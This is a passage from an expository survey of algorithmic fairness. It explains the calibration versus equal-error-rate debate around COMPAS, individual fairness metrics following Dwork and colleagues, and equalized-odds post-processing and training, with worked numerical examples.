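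Suppose there are 1,000 defendants of each race, and that 400 of the black defendants have a 10% risk, 400 a 20% risk and 200 a 40% risk. The official detains the 200 with a 40% risk, of whom 120 would not have reoffended. The false positive rate is 15% for black defendants and zero for white defendants. An auditor would detect this scheme from the error rates but not from a calibration check.

This official hides information about a group in order to favour it, whereas lenders who practised redlining did so to exclude a group. More generally, a designer can add random noise to the favoured group's accurate scores and then recalibrate them. The new scores cluster more closely around the group's average, so if that average is on the safe side of the threshold, everyone's score may be too. An outsider who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the designer threw information away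 or never had it, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend inspecting the algorithm itself. They knew of no organisation that had done this on purpose, but carelessness can have similar effects, and their own simple model ranked Broward defendants slightly better than COMPAS did.

Hedden can accept all of this, since he never called calibration sufficient. Other philosophers doubt that it is even necessary. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects to the usual argument for calibration, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whoever receives them. Each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example below, everyone has a score of 8, which should mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The percentages show how often the outcome actually occurs in each group, and the eight smallest groups are the same size.

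| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. For Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, an 8 means 80% if she is classed as white, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a young white woman. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution. Calibrating the score for every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor could do that, because the people whose outcomes a predictor gets wrong are themselves a group.

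Hu thinks that simplified examples hide the difficulty. In Hedden's example, each person has only a coin and a room, and the coin's label already contains everything relevant about the coin. However, the objection does not support ProPublica's side, because error rates are also facts about groups and do not show how the tool treats Emily. Hu claims only that the best-known justification for calibration fails, not that calibration is worthless.

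The philosopher Benjamin Eva offers a counterexample, which Hu discusses. A tool assigns a 5% accident risk to drivers with good credit and a 10% risk to drivers with bad credit. The real rates are 2.5% and 5% among old drivers, but 3.75% among young drivers whatever their credit. The tool is miscalibrated by age, yet its errors favour the old at one score and the young at the other, and they cancel on average. Eva concludes that the tool is fair to both age groups. Hu is not persuaded, because the tool sorts young drivers by credit, which is unrelated to their accident risk. Undercharging one driver does little for another of the same age who is overcharged.

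Lippert-Rasmussen raises a different doubt in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. In ordinary hiring, people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias, and it is hard to see why a computer should be held to a stricter standard.

### The case for equal error rates

If neither of two defendants, one black and one white, would be arrested again if released, they seem to have equal claims to stay out of jail, because they do not differ in the outcome that worries the court. In ProPublica's data, however, black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher risk. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) contrasts the ideas behind equal error rates and calibration. Equal error rates reflect the idea that people with the same outcome should receive similar treatment, while calibration reflects the idea that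 people who are equally likely to have the outcome should receive similar treatment.

The usual objection is that courts cannot know the outcome in advance. In the example with known risks, a harmless member of group A is more likely to be in jail only because a larger share of group A's harmless members had a 50% risk. A harmless member of group B with that risk would be in jail too. The philosopher Robert Long, whom Hu quotes, argues that such defendants can complain that they were jailed by mistake, but cannot use the unequal rates to show that their group exposed them to a higher risk of that mistake. This seems right if the estimates are equally informative for both groups. If they are not, harmless members of one group are worse off because the court knows less about them, and their complaint is much stronger.

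Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, connects error rates to how a user should act. Predictive parity helps a user decide what to believe about a person, but fairness usually concerns what the user does, which also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though the baby almost certainly does not have rabies, because an untreated infection is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

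Legal systems express such judgments as standards of proof or as ratios of mistakes, as in William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but could convict black defendants when guilt was more likely than not, everyone would recognise racial discrimination. Hellman suggests comparing the false positive rate with the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate among black defendants and about half of it among white defendants. It looks as if someone had decided that releasing a dangerous person was the worse mistake for black defendants, and that jailing a harmless person was the worse mistake for white defendants.

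Hellman admits that unequal ratios of error rates can mislead, because of infra-marginality. In the example with known risks, the ratio is nearly eight times as high in group A as in group B, even though the court applies the same threshold to both groups and so weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way in each. Unequal ratios are therefore a reason to suspect unfairness, not unfairness in themselves. On this point Hellman and Hedden are closer than they first seem.

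But Hellman argues that the suspicion also obliges the user to make an effort to check whether the labels are biased, and that the obligation grows with the harm. Even if the data are accurate, using them may compound an earlier injustice, and greater accuracy would not remove this objection. Suppose that prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for this reason makes no factual mistake, but it uses a wrong done to them as grounds for a further burden. A score could do the same by counting early school leaving against black defendants whose schools were bad.

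Scholars also disagree about whose treatment to compare. Hellman compares the black and white people whom a tool scores. The legal scholar Aziz Huq includes everyone the policy affects, and asks whether crime control does a minority more harm than good overall. Since much violent crime happens within racial groups, Huq also counts the black victims of released black defendants, whom Hellman's comparison leaves out. Huq's question is closer to social alignment, but it allows benefits to some members of a minority to make up for the mistaken jailing of others.

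### Outside the decision

Green thinks the dilemma arises because researchers look only at the moment of decision. He calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness, after formal equality, the principle of treating like cases alike. A college that applies the same standards for grades and test scores to every applicant satisfies formal equality, but if black children have worse schools, it also passes that disadvantage on. To apply substantive equality, the college would instead consider whether social hierarchies produced the difference between the applicants and whether its decision helps to maintain those hierarchies.

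On this view, neither choosing one criterion nor balancing several addresses the real problem. Green recommends reducing both the disparities that feed into decisions and the harm that unfavorable decisions cause people. For example, if defendants with high scores received help with housing or transport to court instead of being jailed, a gap in false positive rates would matter much less.

The theorem still holds, but on this view governments can change two things it takes as given, the base rates and the consequences of a classification. Equalizing the base rates might not be enough, because Hedden's rooms had equal base rates and very different error rates. The whole spread of risk would have to become similar across groups. That could take generations, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime.

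Hedden gives similar practical advice. He compares prediction with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but is hard on poor commuters. He argues that a city would do better to keep the charge simple and cut poorer people's taxes than to add exemptions. Likewise, a society might leave an accurate predictor alone and pursue reparations or criminal justice reform. He concedes that such measures may be politically impossible, and that it may then be right to modify or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself. Green thinks calling such a predictor fair is part of the problem, because doing so helps to legitimise the institution that uses the predictor.

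Hu complains that writers on this subject answer one another's examples without settling what they mean by "fair". Their differences are clearest when nobody disputes the numbers. Suppose a court's risk estimates for groups A and B are correct, and group A has more high-risk members because of bad schools and lost jobs. Hedden asks whether the prediction is fair, and would find nothing unfair in it. Corbett-Davies and Goel ask whether the decision holds people to one standard, and it does. Hellman also asks about the decision, but would hesitate to impose further hardship on people because of a risk that came from injustice. Green would ask why group A's risk is higher and why a 50% risk should be enough to jail anyone.

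So the first step of the argument from theorem to dilemma combines a condition on belief with a condition on treatment, and a predictor that violates one is not automatically unfair in the same sense as one that violates the other. But the court still has a hard choice between using one threshold for both groups and using separate ones. If it uses one, harmless people in group A will go to jail three times as often as harmless people in group B. If it uses two, it will jail some people and release others whose risk is the same. Hedden mentions separate thresholds as a possible remedy for injustice elsewhere, and Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that a lender might sometimes use them to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A judge could not work out from either concession how many additional crimes or mistaken detentions a fairer distribution would be worth.

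## Treating similar people similarly

A predictor can satisfy a group criterion and still treat a particular person badly. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*, written five years before the COMPAS dispute. Individual fairness requires a system to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. The paper turned this requirement into a constraint that a computer can apply.

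### A constraint on every pair of people

The constraint compares two distances. The first is a metric, d, which measures how different two people are for a particular task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (complete difference). Two people might be close as borrowers but far apart as candidates for a nursing job.

The second distance measures how differently the system treats them. The system gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M_x, and then draws an outcome at random. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. If one visitor to a bank's website sees three credit cards with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another sees them with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is 0.1. For a yes-or-no decision it is simply the difference in the chance of a yes. Writing TV for this distance, the constraint is

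TV(M_x, M_y) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

Within this limit the operator can pursue its own goals. Let L(x, o) be the operator's loss when person x receives outcome o. The best classifier for the operator solves this problem:

minimise the average over all x of Σ_o M_x(o) × L(x, o), subject to the constraint above

The sum runs over the outcomes, and each M_x must be a probability distribution. Since the loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same distribution satisfies the constraint.

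Suppose the metric is the difference between two people's chances of repaying a loan, and a loan earns the lender 1,000 dollars if the borrower repays and costs it 10,000 if not. On average, lending to an applicant with a 97% chance of repaying earns 670 dollars, while lending to one with an 87% chance loses 430. Without the fairness constraint, the lender would accept the first and reject the second. But the applicants are at distance 0.1, so their chances of acceptance can differ by at most 0.1. The lender does best by always accepting the first and accepting the second 90% of the time, which earns an average of 283 dollars from the two together.

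The constraint does not always help the less favoured person. If one applicant has a 95% chance of repaying and the other has an 85% chance, the lender expects to gain $450 from the first and lose $650 on the second. Under the constraint, the lender does best by accepting the first applicant 10% of the time and never accepting the second. The first applicant will probably be refused a loan that the lender would otherwise have made, and the second gains nothing.

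The constraint makes it hard to avoid deciding by lot, odd as that may seem, because a fixed threshold gives opposite answers to two almost identical people just above and just below it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, proved a general version of this for rules that give definite answers. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, reports a related objection by Johnson and Jordan that such a principle would forbid sensible cut-offs like a minimum driving age.

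Dwork and colleagues also offer a stricter measure of how differently two people are treated, based on ratios. If two people are a distance of 0.1 apart, the first measure allows one a 10% chance of an outcome and the other no chance. The stricter measure allows their chances to differ by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11. With this measure, the constraint generalises differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without revealing much about anyone in it.

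### Who sets the metric and who applies it

The paper's main example came from a 2010 newspaper report about the credit card company Capital One. The company used a tracking network called [x+1] to decide which cards to show visitors to its website first. The network sorted visitors into 66 categories by browsing history, location and shopping habits. Choosing cards this way raised the possibility of steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit.

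Dwork and colleagues divide the work among three parties. The untrusted vendor, here Capital One, wants to classify people. The data owner, here the tracking network, holds the records and applies the constraint. A regulator imposes the metric, or a civil rights organisation proposes one, and it is public so that people can dispute and improve it. The vendor can still express its preferences through the loss function, and it can mine data without worrying about regulators. It cannot widen the differences in treatment by later using the categories for something else, unless it also uses other information about the person.

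This is an early formal statement of what Korinek and Balwit later called social alignment. The loss function represents the operator's goal, and the metric represents a judgment by society, which takes priority. If unfairness were only a penalty in the loss function, a lender could discriminate whenever the profit was large enough. A hard constraint prevents this regardless of the profit.

The arrangement depends heavily on the data owner. An advertising network earns its money from vendors, so somebody would need to check that it applied the constraint. An auditor who has the metric can do this by comparing pairs of people, even using information that the classifier never had. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence of this kind. They also want the definition to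 include a direction, for instance by ranking the possible decisions, so that it is clear which person the system has harmed.

But a society might want more than similar treatment. Fleisher imagines an admissions system that rejects everyone, and a recidivism score raised by the same large amount for every defendant. Both treat similar people similarly, yet capable students and low-risk defendants have good reason to complain. A college would normally avoid the first system because it needs students. But if a court would rather detain too many people than too few, requiring similar treatment doesn't protect defendants from the second.

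### How far selection rates can differ

Individual fairness limits the difference between groups' selection rates, even though its definition does not mention groups. The limit depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is a pile of earth of the same total weight, spread over the positions of its members, this is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other.

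Dwork and colleagues proved that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows between two groups equals the Earthmover distance between them. (The metric must obey the triangle inequality, so going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly.)

Suppose everyone in group A is at position p, while half of group B is at p and half at q, with d(p, q) = 0.6. Matching the two distributions means moving half of group B a distance of 0.6, so the Earthmover distance is 0.3. A classifier that selects nobody at p and 60% of the people at q reaches this limit, because it selects none of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 0.3.

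Matching each member of one group with a member of the other shows why no classifier can exceed the limit. The chances of selection in each pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' selection rates differ by at most the average distance across pairs. The smallest average that any matching can achieve is the Earthmover distance. The proof that some classifier always reaches the limit uses duality, a standard method that turns one linear program into another with the same optimal value.

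Individual fairness nearly guarantees demographic parity when two groups are distributed almost identically under the metric. If their distributions are far apart, it allows but does not require a large gap in outcomes between the groups.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues discuss a lender with two advertisements, one for a good loan and one for a worse one. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 100 people belong to a minority, and 90 of them have low credit scores. Of the 900 people in the majority, 90 also have low credit scores. The metric treats people with similar credit as nearly identical and people in different credit classes as very different.

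If the lender shows the good loan only to people with high credit, 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it. A hostile lender could replace the worse advertisement with an insulting message. The lender would still be treating similar people alike, but would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

Adding demographic parity to the constraint would force the lender to ignore credit altogether. The lender would have to treat people with low credit the same way in both groups, and the groups' overall rates could then match only if it treated people with high credit that way too.

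Dwork and colleagues propose a solution they call fair affirmative action, which keeps demographic parity and still treats similar people similarly within each group, but relaxes that requirement between groups. It first matches each member of the minority to a probability distribution over members of the majority. Together these distributions must cover the majority evenly, similar members of the minority must get similar distributions, and the average distance between people and their matches must be as small as possible. The linear program then runs on the majority alone, with a loss function adjusted to include the lender's losses on the minority. Each member of the minority receives the average treatment of their matches.

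In the example, each minority member with low credit has a one-in-nine chance of a match with a majority member who has low credit, and an eight-in-nine chance of a match with one who has high credit. The table shows the chance of seeing the good loan if the lender still shows it to every majority member with high credit and none with low credit.

| | Low credit | High credit | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
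| Majority | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Minority, similarity constraint only | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Minority, fair affirmative action | 89% | 100% | 90% |

Because the matching keeps distances small, the lender cannot meet its quota by deliberately choosing the weakest members of the minority. But low-credit members of the majority have an obvious complaint, since they never see the good loan and most minority members with the same credit do. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average size of such violations of similar treatment is at most the average distance in the matching, which is about 0.8 here.

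One defence is that the metric was wrong. If unequal access to resources has left people's potential undeveloped, the strongest members of the minority may really resemble the strongest members of the majority. One could then adjust the metric, as some colleges do by adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. This defence seems more convincing for a college place than for a loan, which the borrower has to start repaying soon.

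### Learning the metric from people

Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their framework. They point to existing measures as possible starting points, such as credit scores and a system that finds similar heart patients for doctors. They also suggest asking experts about pairs of people.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to do this with few questions. A "human fairness arbiter", someone fair-minded who knows the field, compares people and estimates exact distances between them. Comparisons, such as whether Ann is more like Bob or Carol, are fairly easy. Exact distances are much harder to give consistently, so the method uses few of them.

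The method relies on underestimates of distance, which are safe because they only make the constraint stricter. Suppose the arbiter says that Bob is 0.5 from Ann and Carol is 0.3 from Ann. By the triangle inequality, Bob and Carol must be at least 0.2 apart, so the designer can use 0.2 without asking about that pair. To estimate everyone's distance from Ann, the designer first has the arbiter sort people by their similarity to her, using only comparisons. The designer then asks for the exact distances of the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the designer splits the list in half and does the same for each half. The number of exact distances needed grows much more slowly than the number of people.

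But if Bob and Carol are both 0.3 from Ann, they could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 apart, and the method uses 0 as its estimate. The operator must then treat them identically even if they are very different. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

Ilvento assumes in the main results that arbiters agree. In practice they won't, and Ilvento regards strong disagreement as a reason for discussion, or for a different procedure if society has no shared view. The paper leaves open who should choose the arbiters, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

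*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) asked people to judge recidivism predictions in actual cases and used their judgments to test several methods of learning a fairness metric. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes alternatives that need no metric in advance, only an oracle that recognises fairness violations.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, removed the need for exact distances and perfect answers by using only comparisons and allowing for mistakes, which are more likely when the choice is close. For example, if the squared distances from Ann to Bob and Carol are 1 and 2, the respondent correctly chooses Bob as closer to Ann 73% of the time. The method looks for weights on people's features, and on combinations of features,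 that make the observed answers likely. It starts with a rough estimate and improves it step by step. Olson and colleagues proved that the result approaches the true metric as the numbers of people and steps grow, if the metric has the assumed form.

In the experiments, classifiers trained with the learned metric were about equally fair by the true metric, with less than 1% difference on the fairness measure. But the researchers invented the true metrics and simulated the answers. In the synthetic tests, the method used roughly 840,000 answers about 120 people, far more than any panel could give.

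The model also treats mistakes as random. Fleisher objects to human arbiters because people have implicit biases that push their judgments in the same direction, so asking more people does not cancel the biases out. If most respondents see a black and a white applicant with the same record as less alike than they are, a method like this will learn that bias. Ilvento suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive feature should matter and checking their answers against those of arbiters who cannot see it, but accepts that this would not remove all bias.

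Standards can also differ between communities. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) separates the judgment of which pairs of people deserve similar scores from the judgment of how far apart those scores may be, and calculates how much a predictor must change when a community's answers change. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 33, 67 and 100. One standard limits the difference between the first two, and between the last two, to 17 points. Another applies the same limit only to the middle two. Either standard can be met without moving any score by more than about 8 points, but meeting both requires moving some scores by about 25. With more people, meeting both can require changes many times larger than meeting one, so an operator can avoid large changes by finding out which standard applies before adjusting the scores. Shah also points out that comparisons within communities are not enough,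 because a system could satisfy them while giving everyone in one community the lowest score and everyone in another the highest.

### Moral judgments inside the metric

Even a perfectly measured similarity metric depends on a view of which traits should count. In one of Fleisher's examples, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. A system gives them chances of admission of 0.9 and 0.7. If the metric ignores wealth and puts the applicants only 0.01 apart, the 0.2 gap in their chances is unfair, but leaving wealth out is itself a moral judgment. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, though it may still be a useful tool.

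*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment to decide which demographic features should count when judging whether defendants are similar for recidivism scoring. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants who received very different scores even though a similarity function rates them as alike, and say whether the difference is fair. If they often say yes, the function has presumably missed something relevant. If the function does worse with race included, the designers would leave race out. The experiment makes the moral judgment explicit, but it shows only what respondents think is fair, and they may be wrong.

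Dwork and colleagues never claimed that mathematics would supply the metric. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, reads them as avoiding a circular definition by leaving the metric open to public revision, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls. Fleisher's argument therefore seems decisive against individual fairness as a definition, but much weaker against it as an institution. Lenders and colleges already decide which differences matter, usually in private, and a public metric would let others challenge those decisions.

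Some values may also have no common scale. An admissions officer might be unable to rank a gifted violinist against a gifted physicist, even after one of them gains a few extra marks. Fleisher argues that when similarity depends on such values, no number can represent it. A designer could set the distance between the two applicants to 1, but the constraint would then not limit how differently they are treated.

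### What the data reveal

Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities that a decision should depend on, such as ability or perseverance, from the features that an institution can observe, such as test scores. They describe one view, "what you see is what you get", in which observed differences roughly match real differences. In another view, "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same qualities, or institutions should treat them as if they did, and large observed differences come from bias in society or measurement.

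Suppose a test understates the ability of everyone in group B by 10 points. An applicant from group A might then score 70 while an equally able applicant from group B scores 60. A constraint based on test scores lets the college treat them differently. Equal selection rates would correct this if ability has the same distribution in both groups. But if the test is accurate and the groups differ in ability, equal rates would favour less able applicants from one group over more able ones from the other. Friedler and colleagues show that each approach can fail under the assumptions that support the other.

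They place *Fairness Through Awareness* in the first camp because its metric concerns real similarity, which nobody can know without assuming something about how the data arose. This is a little unfair, because the paper allows human judgment to correct the metric and includes a procedure for affirmative action. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues more generally that the two kinds of fairness seem to conflict only because people have not fully stated their assumptions and their reasons for using each in a given context. But a college that states them still has to decide whether to believe the test, and it cannot decide that from the scores alone.

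### Fair parts and an unfair whole

A regulator who approved every metric and checked every classifier could still end up with an unfair system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, there are individually fair classifiers that become unfair when they compete for the same people, whatever rule breaks ties.

Suppose an employer and a grocery company bid for a website's only advertising slot. The employer bids 80% of the time for each of two equally qualified people, one of whom is a new parent. The grocery company, which always outbids the employer, bids 75% of the time for the parent and 25% of the time for the other person, because they differ as customers. Although each company treats people fairly for its own task, the parent sees the job advertisement 20% of the time (0.25 × 0.8) and the other person sees it 60%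 of the time.

One remedy is for the website to pick an advertiser at random and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If it picks each advertiser half the time, both people see the job advertisement 40% of the time. Neither classifier has to change, but the website shows fewer advertisements overall because the slot sometimes stays empty.

Small differences in treatment can also add up when several decisions concern the same opportunity. Suppose two students are at distance 0.1, and each of four colleges independently admits the first with a 30% chance and the second with a 20% chance. Their chances of at least one offer are 76% and 59%, a gap of 17 points. A fair system stays fair when another fair college is added if every student already has at least an even chance of an offer and the new college also gives every student at least an even chance.

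Quotas can make it impossible to treat similar applicants similarly. Suppose a college must fill 20 places from 60 applicants, and at least half the places must go to a group of 10. Each member of the group has five exact equals among the other 50 applicants. The college has to admit all 10 members, which leaves 10 places for everyone else. Members of the group are then certain to get in, while their exact equals outside it have an average chance of 20%.

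Group criteria have similar problems and can also hide them. An employer whose job advertisements reach too few women might bid more to reach women in general. The advertisements could then reach qualified women and men at equal rates but still rarely reach mothers, because companies selling household goods keep outbidding the employer for them. The employer might lack the data to notice this, since the law may forbid it to record who is a parent.

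## Training predictors with equal error rates

Equalized odds is much easier to impose on a real system than individual fairness, because it requires only records of people's groups and outcomes, not a metric that somebody has to supply and defend. A designer can correct a finished predictor or build the requirement into training. Correction is far simpler, but researchers have reached different conclusions about whether it also produces the most accurate fair predictor.

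### Correcting a finished predictor

Hardt and colleagues proposed a simple method, post-processing, in the paper that introduced equalized odds. It bases each decision only on a person's score and group, so the designer only has to know how the scores are distributed among people with each label in each group.

A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows which error rates are possible for that group as the threshold changes. It plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. When the threshold is above every score, nobody counts as positive and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until everyone counts as positive and both equal one. The curve therefore runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. It bulges towards the top left if the score is informative and is a straight diagonal if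 the score is useless.

A designer can also reach points between those on the curve by choosing between thresholds at random. Suppose one threshold gives a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60%, and another gives 30% and 80%. Tossing a coin to pick the threshold for each person gives 20% and 70%. By mixing thresholds this way, a designer can give a group any pair of rates in the region between the diagonal and the curve, with any dents in the curve filled in. Equalized odds requires the same pair for every group, so the solution must lie where all the groups' regions overlap. The best point is on the upper left edge of the overlap, and its exact position depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

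Suppose the college improves its entry test for group A, so that 90% of completers and 10% of non-completers pass, while group B's rates stay at 80% and 20%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the college's best way to equalize error rates is to give group A the same rates as group B. It would admit a random 87.5% of the members of group A who passed and a random 12.5% of those who failed. Then 80% of group A's completers (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125) and 20% of its non-completers get in. As with the procedure of Pleiss and colleagues, nobody in group B gains.

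Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because the groups only need the same true positive rate. If the score takes many values, one fixed threshold per group is enough, and no decisions need to be randomized.

Hardt and colleagues proved that correction loses nothing if the score is the true probability of a positive label given everything on record about the person, including their group. Their proof replaces the best fair rule that uses the full records with one that uses only a person's score and group. The new rule picks a random person with the same score and group and copies the original rule's decision for that person. Both groups' error rates stay the same because the score already contains all the information in the record about the label.

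They also proved a bound for imperfect scores. Let d be the largest difference, across all groups, labels and thresholds, between the share of people above the threshold under the actual score and the share under the ideal one. If no mistake has a loss above 1, correcting the actual score gives an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the best possible. When d is 0.01, or one percentage point, the excess loss is at most about 0.028.

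### Credit scores under five rules

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, belonging to people who were Asian, black, Hispanic or white. The scores ranged from 300 to 850. A positive label meant that the person did not fall 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 82% of people with that score had a positive label. The researchers therefore assumed a lender that makes money on anyone with more than an 82% chance of a positive label. Lending to a defaulter costs this lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a good borrower.

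| Rule | Who qualifies | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | People above the most profitable threshold for their race | 100% |
| Race-blind | People above one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
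| Demographic parity | The same share of each group | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores were most accurate for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy, but equalized odds requires it to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group for which the scores work worst, however small that group is. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race. The race-blind rule cost almost nothing but left black non-defaulters much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones, a difference that demographic parity reversed.

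The percentages are better read as an illustration than as an estimate of what a bank would lose. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it made the differences between the rules easier to see, but only about 2% of people with a score of 620 default on a particular new loan.

### A predictor that correction ruins

Woodworth, Gunasekar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that post-processing, which Srebro had helped propose, can fail badly. They constructed a case in which post-processing the most accurate predictor produces one no better than a coin toss, although a good fair predictor exists.

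In a hypothetical set of 1,000 borrowers, half repay. Each borrower's group and repayment label are coded 1 or 0, and the two match 90% of the time. Another binary feature, X, matches the label 80% of the time. Group and X are independent among borrowers with the same label.

| Group | X | Repay | Default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
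| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The most accurate rule accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It makes only 100 mistakes, but it ignores X and is as discriminatory as possible, with true and false positive rates of 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. Post-processing can use only this rule's decision and the person's group, which here carry the same information. Everyone in a group must therefore have the same chance of a loan, and equalized odds requires that chance to be the same in both groups. Whatever chance the lender picks, half of its decisions will be wrong.

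A rule that accepts everyone with X = 1 has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It makes 200 mistakes, compared with 500 after the correction. More generally, for any small error rate ε, if group matches the label with probability 1 − ε and X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, the rule based on X is wrong 2ε of the time, while the corrected predictor is wrong half the time.

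The last column of the table shows why this does not contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. The learner discarded the information in X by reducing each probability to a yes or a no. If it had kept the four probabilities, the lender could have set a threshold of 80% in group 1 and 10% in group 0, and so accepted exactly the people with X = 1.

However, keeping probabilities is not always enough. Suppose the learner must produce a linear score from only one feature. It will use group rather than X, because group gives a mean squared error of 0.09 and X gives 0.16. Correcting that score raises the error to 0.25, the same as giving everyone a score of 0.5. Designers often restrict models in similar ways because a model with too much freedom will fit accidental patterns in a limited dataset.

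### Training first, then correcting

Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness generally has to enter during training. They proposed a procedure with two steps, each of which uses half of the data:

1. Among the predictors the designer is willing to consider, choose the one with the fewest errors whose true and false positive rates differ between the groups by no more than a small tolerance.
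2. Post-process this predictor on the other half of the data to reduce the remaining difference.

The tolerance is necessary because exact equality in a sample is usually impossible. If two people in one group have a positive label and three in the other do, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. The rates match only when the predictor gets all five people right or all five wrong.

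The correction is necessary because a search through many predictors may find one that looks fair in the sample by luck. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the unfairness left after training alone can grow with the complexity of the set of predictors. Post-processing a yes-or-no predictor sets only four numbers, the chance of acceptance for each combination of prediction and group, so the result is much less likely to look fair by luck. If the groups' error rates differ by at most α after training, removing the difference adds at most α to the error.

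Suppose the set contains a predictor that satisfies equalized odds exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure's result then meets two bounds:

error above that of the fair predictor ≤ C₁ × √((V + log(1/δ)) / (n × P))

remaining difference in error rates ≤ C₂ × √(log(1/δ) / (n × P))

Here n is the number of people in the data, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated a set of predictors is. P is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and label. For the college, the rarest combination is completers from group B, who make up 200 of 2,000 applicants.

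Halving either bound takes about four times as much data. If the rarest combination made up 1% of the population instead of 10%, the college would need ten times as much data. Since n × P is roughly the number of people in the rarest combination, collecting more records from group A would not improve the bounds.

Even checking a finished predictor requires data on this scale. One of the paper's guarantees is that about 103,000 people are enough to tell a fair predictor from one whose error rates differ by at least 10 points, with 95% confidence, when the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 10% of the population. That figure is conservative, but any such test needs more data as the rarest combination gets rarer. A regulator could avoid this by measuring unfairness as a share of the whole population, but then a predictor could pass no matter how badly it treated a small enough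 group. Woodworth and colleagues see the need for data as a useful incentive to collect more data on minorities.

### A hard computation and an easier criterion

The two-step procedure makes nearly the best possible use of the data, but for almost any interesting set of predictors, no known method can carry out its training step efficiently. Computer scientists usually avoid such problems by using linear scores and replacing the count of errors with a smoother penalty, such as the hinge loss, which grows as a score moves further to the wrong side of the threshold.

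Woodworth and colleagues proved that training a predictor with nearly equal error rates can be intractable even with hinge loss. Suppose a linear score has a low hinge loss, and the decisions based on it satisfy equalized odds. In the worst case, it takes exponential time to find any predictor whose loss is within 1/8 of that score's and whose error rates differ between groups by less than 1/8. The proof assumes that a well-known problem about random logical formulas is computationally hard.

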